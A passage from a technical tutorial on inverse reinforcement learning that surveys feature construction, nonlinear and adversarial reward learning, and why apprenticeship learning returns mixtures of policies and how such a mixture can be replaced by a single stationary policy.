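These numbers are again sufficient but not necessary, and Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment used a single two-minute demonstration of each style. The bound is especially loose with one feature per cell, because the agent is in only one cell at a time, so the errors cannot all be large together. Each demonstration's vector of counts then has a length of at most 1/(1 − γ), so Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average is far from its mean, reduces the sufficient number to 8,000 for a grid of any size.

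However, that number applies only to rewards whose weight vector has a Euclidean length of at most 1, which is a severe condition when there is one feature per cell. A reward of 1 in each of 100 cells has a weight vector of length 10. Keeping the same tolerance requires an ε ten times smaller, and therefore 100 times as many demonstrations, or 800,000. If every cell has a reward of 1 or −1, the length is 128 and the number of demonstrations rises to 131 million.

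The more serious problem is that the reward no longer generalises. Each of the 64 regions in Abbeel and Ng's grid contains 256 cells, so a visit to one cell is evidence about the whole region. A weight on a single cell gives no information about neighbouring cells and has no meaning on a different grid, whereas a feature such as "near a pedestrian" applies on any road. With one feature per state and action, the feature counts are the occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Matching them means taking each action in each state as often as the expert did. Hand-chosen features restrict the reward, but they also let behaviour in one place provide evidence about another.

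### Building features from simpler ones

Adding only some combinations of the existing features requires fewer new features. The simplest way to combine features is to multiply them. The product of "fast" and "near pedestrians" equals 1 only when both hold, so a weight of −1 on the product reproduces the true reward exactly. Squares help with some thresholds. The driver who always keeps a distance of 0.5 has an average squared distance of 0.25, while the one who alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 has 0.41, so matching the average square would distinguish them. But adding every square and pairwise product turns fifteen features into 135, which raises the number in Theorem 2 from 19,000 to about 232,000. Products of three would add hundreds more features. The learner therefore needs some way to select the useful combinations.

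In 2006, Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues proposed a method for this, called MMPBoost, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*. It extends maximum margin planning, which looks for costs (negative rewards) that give the demonstrated path a lower total cost than every alternative, by a margin that grows as the alternative strays further from the demonstration. The original version computed costs as a weighted sum of given features, which Ratliff and colleagues considered arguably its most restrictive assumption. MMPBoost repeats five steps.

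1. Fit the weights of the current features to the demonstrations.
2. Run a planner to find the best path under the resulting costs, with a discount on places the demonstration did not visit.
3. Label the places on the planned path as positive examples and those on the demonstrated path as negative examples.
4. Train a classifier, such as a small decision tree, to tell the two groups apart using the basic features.
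5. Apply the classifier to every place on the map and add its output as a new feature.

If the current features can already explain the demonstration, the two paths are nearly the same and the classifier has little to distinguish. If they cannot, the new feature raises the cost of the mistaken path and lowers the cost of the demonstrated one. The classifier can be any nonlinear function of the basic features, but the final cost is still a weighted sum of features.

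One test used paths people had drawn on aerial photographs. The basic features were the greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. Linear planning performed poorly with these features because a weighted sum of blurred copies is just another blurred image. It assigned a high cost almost everywhere, and its paths were close to straight lines. MMPBoost did much better on a region not used in training, and the first feature it built was largely a road detector. It also did better than linear planning even when linear planning was given extra features that engineers had designed for the images.

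In another test, Ratliff and colleagues trained an obstacle-avoidance system on 301 examples from several kilometres of an expert driving a large robot by remote control. They compared it with the robot's existing system, which engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing. After a few rounds, the learned costs gave a clearly lower average loss. But MMPBoost started from the engineers' feature maps, so this result concerns improving a good set of features rather than doing without one.

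In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) introduced FIRL, a method that starts with a large collection of simple components, such as a car's speed or its distance to the nearest police car, and combines the relevant ones with a logical "and". FIRL alternates between an optimisation step and a fitting step. The optimisation step solves a quadratic programme to find state rewards that make the expert's actions optimal while staying as close as possible to what the current features can express. The fitting step then approximates these rewards with a regression tree, which splits the states by one component at a time. Each leaf is a combination such as "fast and near police" and becomes a feature for the next round. Components that do not help to predict the reward are left out of the tree.

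Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two driving styles. The "lawful" driver goes fast but not in the right-hand lane, and the "outlaw" goes fast except near police cars. The results below are for the lawful style.

| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Distance from expert's feature counts | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
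| MMPBoost, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Linear maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random policy | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

The policies from both linear methods drove at less than half the expert's speed, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did only slightly better than random. This is surprising for an algorithm designed to match feature counts. The reason may be that the comparison was between single policies, while the algorithm's guarantee of matching the counts applies to the mixture.

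MMPBoost did no better than linear planning, because the many irrelevant features overwhelmed it. Levine and colleagues then tried starting it with a single relevant feature, which indicated the lowest speed. This version matched the expert's average speed exactly, but it sometimes sped in the right-hand lane. Like the imitator in the pedestrian example, it matched the expert on average but did the wrong thing in particular states. Levine and colleagues suggest that FIRL does better because it uses every state to build a feature, while MMPBoost's classifiers use only two paths.

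The test favoured FIRL because both driving rules are logical combinations and the environment contained many distractors. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later applied the same idea to real data. They used Bayesian inference to find useful logical combinations, and report predicting taxi drivers' behaviour with high accuracy from GPS traces. But choosing features remained a problem. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) still described the literature on learning compact reward structures automatically as limited.

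### Replacing the weighted sum

A year after FIRL, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, dropped linearity altogether. Their method, GPIRL, treats the reward as an unknown function of the features and places a Gaussian process over it. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a formula called the kernel determines how closely the values at two points go together. GPIRL's basic kernel is

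k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ_j λ_j (x_j − x′_j)²),

where x and x′ are the feature values of two states and β sets the overall scale. States with similar features get similar rewards. The method learns each λ_j from the demonstrations, and a feature whose λ_j is close to zero stops affecting the reward. In the pedestrian example, large values for both features would allow the reward to be −1 for "fast and near people" and 0 everywhere else.

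GPIRL searches for the rewards and kernel settings that maximise the sum of two log-probabilities. The first is the log-probability of the expert's actions, assuming that better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes are possible. The second is the log-probability of the rewards under the Gaussian process, which favours simple functions. The method inverts a matrix at every step, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states in the matrix, so it learns rewards for a limited set of states and infers the rest.

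The main test was a grid of 32 by 32 cells containing coloured objects. A cell had a positive reward if it was within three cells of one colour and within two cells of another. It had a negative reward if it was within three cells of the first colour but more than two cells from the second, and zero reward otherwise. No sum of separate scores for the two distances can reproduce this pattern. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, which is at least 128 observed actions on a grid of 1,024 cells, GPIRL consistently learned rewards that performed as well as the true one, even when Levine and colleagues added more irrelevant colours.

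Linear maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning improved with more demonstrations but never caught up, because it could not represent the reward. FIRL also performed worse, probably because it assumes an optimal expert and these demonstrations were noisy. It learned an overly complicated reward under which the expert's mistakes would have been optimal.

A second test used the highway and the rule about police cars. With the distance features split into discrete bins, GPIRL was only modestly better than earlier methods on the training roads, but much better on new roads. The earlier methods had found rewards that fitted the training roads without using the right features. Levine and colleagues note that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and they expect linear methods to perform comparably when good features are already known.

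Neural networks later replaced Gaussian processes, since they scale more easily to large datasets and raw sensor readings. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner used them in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015). To train such a network, one adjusts its parameters θ in the direction

Σ_s (μ_E(s) − μ_θ(s)) · ∂r_θ(s)/∂θ,

where μ_E(s) and μ_θ(s) are the expected numbers of visits to state s by the expert and by the learner's current policy. The update raises the reward of states that the expert visits more often than the learner does, and lowers it where the learner goes too often. For a linear reward, ∂r/∂w is just φ(s), and the whole expression becomes the difference between the two sets of feature counts. Linear feature matching is therefore a special case of this procedure, in which the network has a single layer and its inputs are the designer's features.

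Calculating the learner's visits requires a model of the environment and solving a new planning problem after every update. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) avoids this by training a policy alongside the reward, running it to collect sample trajectories and reweighting these to estimate what an exact calculation would give. With neural-network rewards trained this way, a real robot learned to put plates in a dish rack and to pour from one cup into another.

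Adversarial imitation goes a step further by replacing w·φ with a classifier. The starting point is a contest that Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, use to describe apprenticeship learning in general. Written with rewards instead of costs, it is

minimise over policies π: maximise over rewards R in a given class: (expert's value under R − value of π under R).

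If the reward class contains every w·φ with w of length at most 1, the inner maximum is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of feature counts. If it contains every reward between −1 and 1, the inner maximum is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures. The two drivers in the pedestrian example have the same feature counts, so the first distance is 0. But the expert spends a discounted total of 5 steps in each of two situations and the imitator spends 5 in each of the other two, so the difference in occupancy is 20, the largest possible when γ = 0.9.

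Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL, 2016) makes this contest practical for large problems. A neural network learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The learner receives a higher reward for pairs that the network classifies as the expert's, and the two take turns training. When the network can do no better than guess, it assigns every pair a probability of one half.

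GAIL resembles Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an online post that compares their algorithm with a proposal for imitating people, interprets the algorithm's weights as a classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far. The algorithm then uses reinforcement learning to search for a policy that the classifier classifies as the expert. GAIL replaces the linear classifier with a neural network.

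Ho and Ermon compared GAIL on nine simulated control tasks with copying the expert's actions and with two apprenticeship methods that use restricted classes of reward. On the harder physics-based tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, regardless of the number of demonstrations. On the simulated ant, both restricted methods did worse than choosing actions at random. On the humanoid, GAIL matched the expert, while copying never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. Copying needed less data than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with a simple arm.

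These results are now historical, and later methods have tried to avoid adversarial training. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* describes such training as computationally expensive and difficult to stabilise. Its method improves the policy directly, using successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of features from a given point onwards. The return is still an inner product of these totals and a vector of weights, so the method relies on the same linear identity as Abbeel and Ng's. Junca and Leiva also object to GAIL because its optimisation problem is neither convex in one player's choices nor concave in the other's, which limits what anyone can prove about it.

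### Rewards that depend on history

A more flexible reward function still cannot use information that is missing from its inputs. A network given the same fifteen driving features as the linear method cannot count lane changes, because counting requires memory. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) adds memory with a finite-state machine, which is a small set of stages, such as "has not yet fetched the coffee" and "has the coffee", with rules for moving between them.

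Their method, SMIRL, first learns the machine from the demonstrations. Among machines with up to a fixed number of stages, it searches for one in which the current stage and event leave the fewest possibilities for the next event. It then adds the stage to each state. The reward can depend on this enlarged state alone, so ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works again. On the highway, a stage could record the number of recent lane changes, and the reward could then penalize the fifth change more than the first.

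Within each stage, SMIRL's reward is still a weighted sum of features, so nine features and four stages give 36 weights instead of nine. The method enlarges the state and keeps the reward linear, much as Abbeel and Ng suggested, but it learns the additions to the state from data.

Saqur and colleagues tested SMIRL in a simulated office. In the simplest task, the agent had to reach one location while avoiding obstacles. Abbeel and Ng's method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and SMIRL all succeeded, and SMIRL needed the fewest learning steps. Only SMIRL learned the other four tasks, which were fetching coffee for the office, fetching mail, fetching both, and visiting four places in a fixed order.

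The comparison mostly shows the value of memory, since the other two methods had no record of what the agent had already done. Saqur and colleagues also gave SMIRL optimal demonstrations and the list of relevant events, such as being at the coffee machine. Choosing that list is much like choosing features, and the machine cannot represent an important event that is missing from the list.

### What flexibility costs

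A more flexible class of rewards contains more candidates that explain the same behaviour. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the feasible reward set, which consists of every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. They use a formula that describes the whole set. For a task with a fixed number of steps, a reward is feasible exactly when, at each step h, it has the form

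r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − A_h(s, a) · [1 if the expert never takes a in s, otherwise 0].

Here s′ is the next state, V can be any function that is zero after the last step, and A any function that is never negative. The first two terms are the potential shaping described earlier, with V in place of −Φ, and they do not affect which policy is best. The last term applies a penalty of any size to actions that the expert avoids.

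If there are S states and N actions, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, then V has S free numbers per step and A has S(N − 1). The total is SN, the same as the number of values per step in an unrestricted reward. Perfect knowledge of the expert's policy therefore imposes inequalities on the reward but fixes none of its values. On the 128 by 128 grid with four actions, 65,536 numbers per step remain free to vary, compared with at most fifteen for the linear driving reward. Haug and colleagues found that a restricted class can have the opposite problem, where no reward in it other than zero makes the expert optimal.

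Estimating the feasible set also takes a lot of data. Metelli and colleagues prove that the number of samples has to grow at least in proportion to

H³SN/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S),

where H is the number of steps and ε is now the permitted error in the rewards. This holds even if the learner can query the environment and the expert in any state it likes. The bound contains the square of the number of states. On the grid, S²N alone is about a billion, before multiplying by H³/ε². Junca and Leiva conclude from this line of work that learning the whole set is infeasible for large state spaces.

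But restricting the reward can make the estimate less stable. In one of Metelli and colleagues' examples, each action leads to one of two states, and the reward depends only on the state. The expert's preferred action leads to the first state with probability 0.501, and the alternative does so with probability 0.5. The expert's choice therefore implies that the first state is at least as good as the second. If the learner estimates the first probability as 0.499, it draws the reverse conclusion. Without the restriction, the reward can depend on the action itself, so a small error in the probabilities can move the feasible set only slightly. Metelli and colleagues caution that the example does not show that state-only rewards are unlearnable in general.

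Flexible rewards are also harder to interpret. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the weight on collisions was −0.077 for the "nice" style and +0.234 for the "nasty" style, so the first reward penalizes collisions and the second encourages them. The theory does not guarantee that the weights are correct, but a designer can at least notice one with the wrong sign and change it. A neural network has no short list of feature weights to check. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* describes the rewards learned by adversarial methods as less transparent and impossible to amend. Its method selects relevant features automatically and builds a readable reward from them, which would keep the advantage of a short list without requiring a designer to write it.

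The flexible reward is least reliable away from the demonstrations, where there is no data to constrain it. GPIRL's reward estimate for a state unlike any it has learned from returns towards zero. If the familiar states have negative rewards, the unfamiliar one then looks better only because there is no data about it. Levine and colleagues note that a Gaussian process also provides a measure of uncertainty, and suggest using this to keep a cautious policy out of such regions, but they left that for future work.

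Like Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on the toy road, GAIL can produce good behaviour but a reward that does not favour any behaviour over another. If training succeeds completely, its classifier assigns one half to everything the expert does, so it provides no useful reward for a new environment.

### Bringing in more than demonstrations

Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, so other information has to narrow the choice. Junca and Leiva note that apprenticeship learning requires a set of basis functions (features) in advance, which "can be a nontrivial task". They let the designer supply a rough guess at the costs instead. Their method looks for costs close to this guess under which the learned policy does at least as well as the expert. A parameter controls how strongly the guess counts, and without it the method reduces to the standard form of apprenticeship learning. In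 their experiments, the guess was critical for learning both the costs and the policy. But the guess assigns a cost to each state and action, so the designer still has to write down a reward, though it can be inaccurate.

Another possibility is to learn the features from people. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* argues that specifying every relevant feature in advance is impossible for real tasks, but that learning a reward from raw states is also hard because the robot has to work out which quantities matter and how to combine them at the same time. In the proposed method, a person first teaches the robot individual features, and the robot then learns how to combine them. This can supply a missing feature, provided that the person notices it is missing and the robot's sensors can detect it.

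*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* instead uses comparisons, in which a person looks at two examples of behaviour and picks the better one. Earlier comparison-based methods learned only the weights of hand-coded features, while this one learns the features too. Comparisons can also cover behaviour that no competent expert would demonstrate. A person who would never drive fast past a crowd can still say that it is worse than driving slowly past one, and the pedestrian example lacked this information.

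## Why does the method return a mixture of policies, and what is weak about that?

The reinforcement learning step in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm normally returns a deterministic policy, which takes one fixed action in each state. Expert behaviour is often a compromise that no deterministic policy reproduces. On the toy road, the expert's feature counts were (6, 3), and the algorithm found policies with counts of (0, 0), (9, 0) and (0, 9). None of these is close to the expert's, but choosing the always-right policy with probability 2/3 and the always-middle policy with probability 1/3 gives average counts of (6, 3).

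### The best policies lie at corners

We can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its feature counts. The toy road has 27 deterministic policies, because the car has three choices in each of three lanes. All 27 points lie in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (9, 0) and (0, 9). Some lie along its edges, such as the point at about (4.7, 4.3) for a policy that alternates between the right and middle lanes, but none is at (6, 3).

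The triangle is the convex hull of the 27 points, the set of all their weighted averages. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) call this set the feature expectations polytope in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*. A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. This one contains the counts of every policy, including those that choose at random at each step. If a policy's point lay outside it, some reward weights would give that policy a higher value than every deterministic policy. This is impossible because every Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy.

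A linear reward always reaches its maximum at a corner. The value of a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their values, so it cannot exceed the value of the best point. If several corners tie for the maximum, every point on the edge or face between them is optimal too.

The expert on the toy road lies on the edge between always-right and always-middle, and is optimal if the two lanes have equal weights. Zahavy and colleagues note that an expert who is optimal for some reward lies on the boundary of the polytope. But knowing these weights would not be enough to recover the expert's behaviour. Every policy that avoids the left lane has the same value under them, so reinforcement learning could return any such policy.

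An expert who chooses each of the three lanes equally often has counts of (3, 3), which lie inside the triangle. A small move in any direction stays within the triangle, so for any weights that are not all zero, some policy beats this expert. The missing features that Haug and colleagues studied can put a truly optimal expert in the same position.

### The projection algorithm as a Frank-Wolfe method

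Matching the expert means finding the point in the polytope nearest to μ_E. Checking every deterministic policy is not feasible, since a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions has 4^16,384 of them, a number with almost 10,000 digits. The Frank-Wolfe method, published in 1956, minimises a convex function over such a shape without listing its corners. Zahavy and colleagues show that the projection version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is this method applied to

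h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖²,

which is half the squared distance between the current point x and the expert. Each round has three steps.

1. Compute the gradient x − μ_E, the direction in which h rises fastest.
2. Find the corner y that lies furthest in the opposite direction, which is the one with the largest (μ_E − x)·y.
3. Move to (1 − α)x + αy, choosing α between 0 and 1 to make h as small as possible.

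Step 2 is a reinforcement learning problem with weights μ_E − x, which the projection algorithm also uses. Step 3 is the projection algorithm's move along the line. The method can only produce weighted averages, because the current point starts at the counts of one policy and each round averages it with a corner. Each round multiplies the mixture's existing probabilities by 1 − α and gives the new policy a probability of α.

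The first two rounds on the toy road, with α = 2/3 and α = 3/13, produce a mixture of always-right (51 per cent), always-left (26 per cent) and always-middle (23 per cent). Always-left would be used in about a quarter of the runs, although it was only the arbitrary starting policy and the expert never chooses that lane. One more ordinary round lowers its share to 21 per cent and the distance to the expert from 1.66 to 1.43, but ordinary rounds rarely remove a bad policy from the mixture.

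Zahavy and colleagues therefore add "away steps", which move the current point directly away from the worst policy in the mixture whenever the distance falls more steeply in that direction. On the toy road, an away step in the third round reduces the share of always-left to 1.5 per cent and the distance to 0.27. With away steps, the number of rounds grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε², multiplied by a constant that depends on the shape of the polytope. They also clearly helped in experiments on a 5-by-5 grid and in a driving simulator. The method still returns a mixture, but it finds one faster and puts less weight on bad policies.

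### The same result from a game

Syed and Schapire arrive at mixtures by a different route. They treat apprenticeship learning as a game between an apprentice, who picks a policy, and an adversary, who picks the weights. The adversary tries to make the apprentice look as bad as possible compared with the expert. The features lie between −1 and 1, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the designer must know that more of a feature is never worse. The value of the game is

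v* = max over mixtures ψ of min over weights w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

This is the largest advantage over the expert that the apprentice can guarantee without knowing the weights. It is never negative because, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* would be the same if the adversary chose the weights first. The apprentice could then pick an optimal policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the expert's.

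On the toy road, v* = 0 for the expert with counts of (6, 3), because no policy can increase one count without reducing the other. For the expert at (3, 3), choosing between always-right and always-middle with equal probability gives (4.5, 4.5), which is 1.5 higher on both features. So v* = 1.5, and the apprentice beats the expert by 1.5 whatever the weights are.

Syed and Schapire approximate the best mixture with an algorithm called Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL). It runs for a fixed number of rounds, T, as follows.

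1. Give all k features the same weight.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights and compute its feature counts μ.
3. Give each feature i a score G_i = ((1 − γ)(μ_i − μ_E,i) + 2)/4, which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more the policy exceeds the expert on that feature.
4. Multiply the weight of each feature by β^G_i, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)). Since β is below 1, features on which the policy did well lose the most weight.
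5. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2 until there are T policies.
6. Return the mixture that draws each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

The equal probabilities come from the proof, which Zahavy and colleagues set out in a few lines. Write w_t and π_t for the weights and policy in round t. Each policy is the best response to that round's weights, so its advantage over the expert under those weights is at least v*. The weight updates also ensure that the adversary does almost as well, on average, as if it had used the best fixed weights throughout. The shortfall is called the regret. Together these facts give

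v* ≤ (1/T) Σ_t w_t·(μ(π_t) − μ_E) ≤ min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E) + regret,

where μ(ψ) is the plain average of the T policies' counts. The guarantee therefore applies to the average over all rounds. It does not imply that the last policy, or any other particular one, is good, since each was the best response to weights that kept changing.

The regret shrinks in proportion to √(ln k / T). Syed and Schapire show that

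T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²)

rounds are enough, where ε′ is at most a third of the total error allowed. With 64 features and ε′(1 − γ) = 0.1, this gives T of about 1,870. Doubling the number of features adds only about 310 rounds, while Abbeel and Ng's bound would more than double.

If the designer does not know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire suggest including both the feature and its negative. v* is then zero, because no policy can exceed the expert on both, and MWAL imitates the expert much as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does.

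### Two customers and a coin

Suppose a delivery driver has two customers, A and B, and a run lasts one day. The features are the shares of the day spent on A and on B, and we ignore discounting. The expert spends half of every day on each customer, so the expert's feature counts are (0.5, 0.5). One policy serves only A, with counts of (1, 0), and another serves only B, with counts of (0, 1).

If Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with the A-only policy, its first weights favour B, so it finds the B-only policy. The expert's feature expectations lie halfway between those of the two policies, so the margin is zero and the algorithm stops. MWAL reaches the same mixture by alternating between the two policies. Serving A lowers the weight on A, so B-only is the best policy in the next round, and serving B restores the balance between them.

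Both algorithms return a mixture that chooses which customer to serve by a fair coin flip each morning. Its expected feature counts match the expert's exactly, but no single run resembles the expert's, because one customer gets nothing each day. The chance that the same customer gets nothing for a whole five-day week is 1 in 16.

Longer runs make this worse, because the policy is drawn only once per run. In Abbeel and Ng's formal setting, runs never end, so a driver who follows the mixture flips the coin on the first morning and serves only the chosen customer from then on.

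Under a linear reward, neglecting one customer for a day does not lower the value. With a weight of 0.5 on each customer, every way of dividing the day is worth 0.5. The coin flip is worse only if there are diminishing returns, so that the first hour spent on a customer is worth more than the eighth. If the reward for each customer is the square root of their share of the day, the expert receives a reward of about 1.41 a day and the mixture receives 1. The harm comes from combining the mixture with the linear assumption, because a linear reward gives the same value to balance averaged over days as to balance within each day.

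### Choosing one policy from the set

Abbeel and Ng's first suggestion avoids picking a policy at random by having a person choose one from the set. It relies on the guarantee that, whatever the reward weights, some policy in the set does almost as well as the expert. The guarantee holds because the average value of the policies in the mixture is within ε of the expert's, and the best policy must be at least as good as the average. Syed and Schapire note that, for the same reason, their guarantee applies to at least one policy in MWAL's mixture.

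It is hard to tell which policy that is. If only customer A matters, the A-only policy scores 1, the B-only policy scores 0 and the expert scores 0.5. If only B matters, the two policies' scores are reversed. The demonstrations are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them which policy is better. Gammelli and colleagues' version returns the policy closest to the expert, but both policies are the same distance away, about 0.71, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

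A person who can judge behaviour may be able to choose a policy even if they can't write down reward weights. Abbeel and Ng limit how many policies that person must examine by using Carathéodory's theorem, which states that any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of those points. In a plane, for example, any point inside a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners.

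The theorem holds because the mixture's probabilities have to satisfy only k + 1 equations, one for each feature count and one that makes them add up to 1. With more than k + 1 policies, we can shift probability among them without changing the average counts until one policy's probability reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most k + 1 policies, with the same average counts and the same guarantee. With 64 features, the person would have to inspect at most 65 policies instead of MWAL's 1,870.

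For the fifteen features of the driving simulator, the limit is sixteen policies. But inspecting them is slow if they rarely behave differently. If a bad policy causes an accident once every ten hours on average, an inspector would need to watch it for about 30 hours to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an accident. Watching all sixteen policies for that long would take 480 hours.

A policy chosen by inspection may also fail to match the expert. Abbeel and Ng selected their driving policies this way. For the "nasty" style, the human driver spent 47 per cent of the time in each of the middle and right lanes, while the selected policy spent 32 per cent in the middle lane and 58 per cent in the right lane. The selected policy for the "nice" style came much closer, with none of the reported lane shares differing by more than about four percentage points.

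Sometimes the set contains no acceptable policy. For example, a person who wants both customers served every day would reject both the A-only and B-only policies, and the set contains no others.

### Variation between runs

Abbeel and Ng's other suggestion, mixing, needs no human judgement, but the result of a run depends on which policy is drawn at the start. On the toy road with true weights of (0.2, 0.8), the mixture and the expert both have a value of 3.6. But a run of the mixture returns either 1.8 or 7.2, while the expert's choices at each step largely average out over a run. The standard deviation of the return is about 2.5 for the mixture and 0.6 for the expert.

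In general, if the mixture draws policy i with probability λ_i, the variance of its return is

Σ λ_i · (variance of the return under policy i) + Σ λ_i · (V_i − V)²,

where V_i is the value of policy i and V is the value of the mixture. The algorithm controls V but puts no limit on the second sum. A gap in feature counts of exactly zero is compatible with a large difference between the best and worst policies in the set.

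Abbeel and Ng's experiments provide little evidence about how much this matters, because they evaluated single policies from the set and did not measure the return from running a mixture.

### No single reward to explain the output or to plan with

Each policy in the mixture is optimal for different weights, except the starting policy, which may not be optimal for any. On the toy road, always-right came from weights of about (0.89, 0.45) and always-middle from (0, 1), so the designer gets two sets of weights with a probability for each instead of a single objective. Equal weights would make every policy that avoids the left lane optimal, including these two, so they do not explain why the system drives in the right lane twice as often as in the middle. For an expert inside the polytope, such as the one at (3, 3), only the all-zero reward makes the matching mixture optimal.

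In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) instead learn a single mapping from features to costs, which a planner can use on a new map. However, their method has the same geometric problem. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out that the method has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They add that this happens often, for example when the expert makes mistakes or the planner's model leaves out part of the situation.

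The lack of a single reward matters most when the environment changes, because, as Arora and Doshi argue, a learned reward carries over better than a learned policy. A mixture contains only policies, and the reward weights that produced them are a poor substitute for the expert's reward.

Suppose roadworks close the middle lane of the toy road, and the expert values the right and middle lanes equally. The expert would always drive on the right, for a value of 4.5. Replanning with the weights that produced the always-right policy gives the same result. But the weights that produced the always-middle policy, (0, 1), give both remaining lanes a score of zero, so the new policy may stay in the left lane.

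Rerunning the whole algorithm with the old demonstrations does not solve the problem. The achievable counts now range from (0, 0) to (9, 0), and the closest to the expert's (6, 3) is (6, 0). The best match is therefore a mixture that drives on the right in two-thirds of runs and on the left in the rest, with a value of 3. It matches the time the expert used to spend in the right lane, but the expert would now spend more time there.

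### Many mixtures match equally well

Another problem is that the expert's feature counts may not determine a unique mixture. Minimising the distance to them determines the mixture's average counts, but not necessarily the probability of choosing each policy. Ziebart and colleagues observe that when the demonstrated behaviour is suboptimal, many mixtures match its feature counts, and that Abbeel and Ng propose no method for choosing among them.

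The choice can matter a great deal if the reward isn't exactly linear, as in the earlier example of the car and the pedestrians. The four policies that stay in a single situation have counts of (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), and the expert's counts are (5, 5). For any p between 0 and 1/2, a mixture matches these counts if it draws

- "slow and away from people" and "fast and near people" with probability p each, and
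- "fast and away from people" and "slow and near people" with probability 1/2 − p each.

The true value of this mixture is −10p, because only driving fast near people is penalized. It ranges from 0, the expert's value, to −5.

In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the arbitrary choice of starting policy can determine the outcome. Starting from "slow and away from people" leads to p = 1/2, as we saw earlier. If the algorithm starts from "fast and away from people", the first weights penalise speed and reward being near people, so the next policy is "slow and near people". The expert lies halfway between these two policies, so the algorithm stops with p = 0. Both runs end with a margin of zero, but the second mixture is harmless, while the first drives fast near people half of the time.

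Ziebart and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by choosing the most random distribution over paths that matches the counts, which also yields a single policy.

### When the mixture loses nothing

If the reward is linear and only the expected return matters, none of these problems reduces performance in the training environment, because the guarantee places no condition on how each policy in the mixture behaves.

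Some applications do depend mainly on averages. If a company has 1,000 vans and each flips its own coin in the morning, between 47 and 53 per cent of them will serve customers of type A on about 95 days out of 100. The fleet then divides its time in nearly the same proportions as the expert. This works only if the vans can substitute for one another, because a customer who depends on one particular van is still affected by that van's individual runs.

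How far the drawn policy can fall short of the expert also depends on the expert's skill. If the expert is optimal under the true linear reward, no policy in the mixture can have a higher value than the expert, so the average can equal the expert's value only if every policy in the mixture has that value. When the match is only within ε, the probability of drawing a policy whose value is more than c below the expert's is at most ε/c. If ε = 1, the chance of drawing a policy that falls short by more than 5 is at most 20 per cent. The drawn policy is therefore likely to be much worse than the expert only if the expert is suboptimal under the true reward or the reward isn't linear.

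Syed and Schapire note that the best mixture has no higher expected return than the best stationary policy. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) prove in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that every mixture has a stationary policy with the same value. They prefer stationary policies because these are simpler to describe and prescribe more natural behaviour.

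## Can the mixture be replaced by a single policy?

A short calculation turns a mixture into the stationary policy of equal value that Syed and colleagues proved to exist. Average the occupancy measures of the policies in the mixture, using the mixture's probabilities as weights. Then, in each state, choose each action in proportion to its share of the averaged total:

π(a|s) = Σ_j λ_j x_j(s, a) / Σ_b Σ_j λ_j x_j(s, b).

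Here λ_j is the probability of drawing policy j, and x_j is that policy's occupancy measure. If no policy in the mixture ever reaches a state, the choice of action there does not matter.

### Why the conversion works

The proof uses the Bellman flow constraints, which say that visits to a state have to come from somewhere. The discounted number of visits to s equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow from the states before it:

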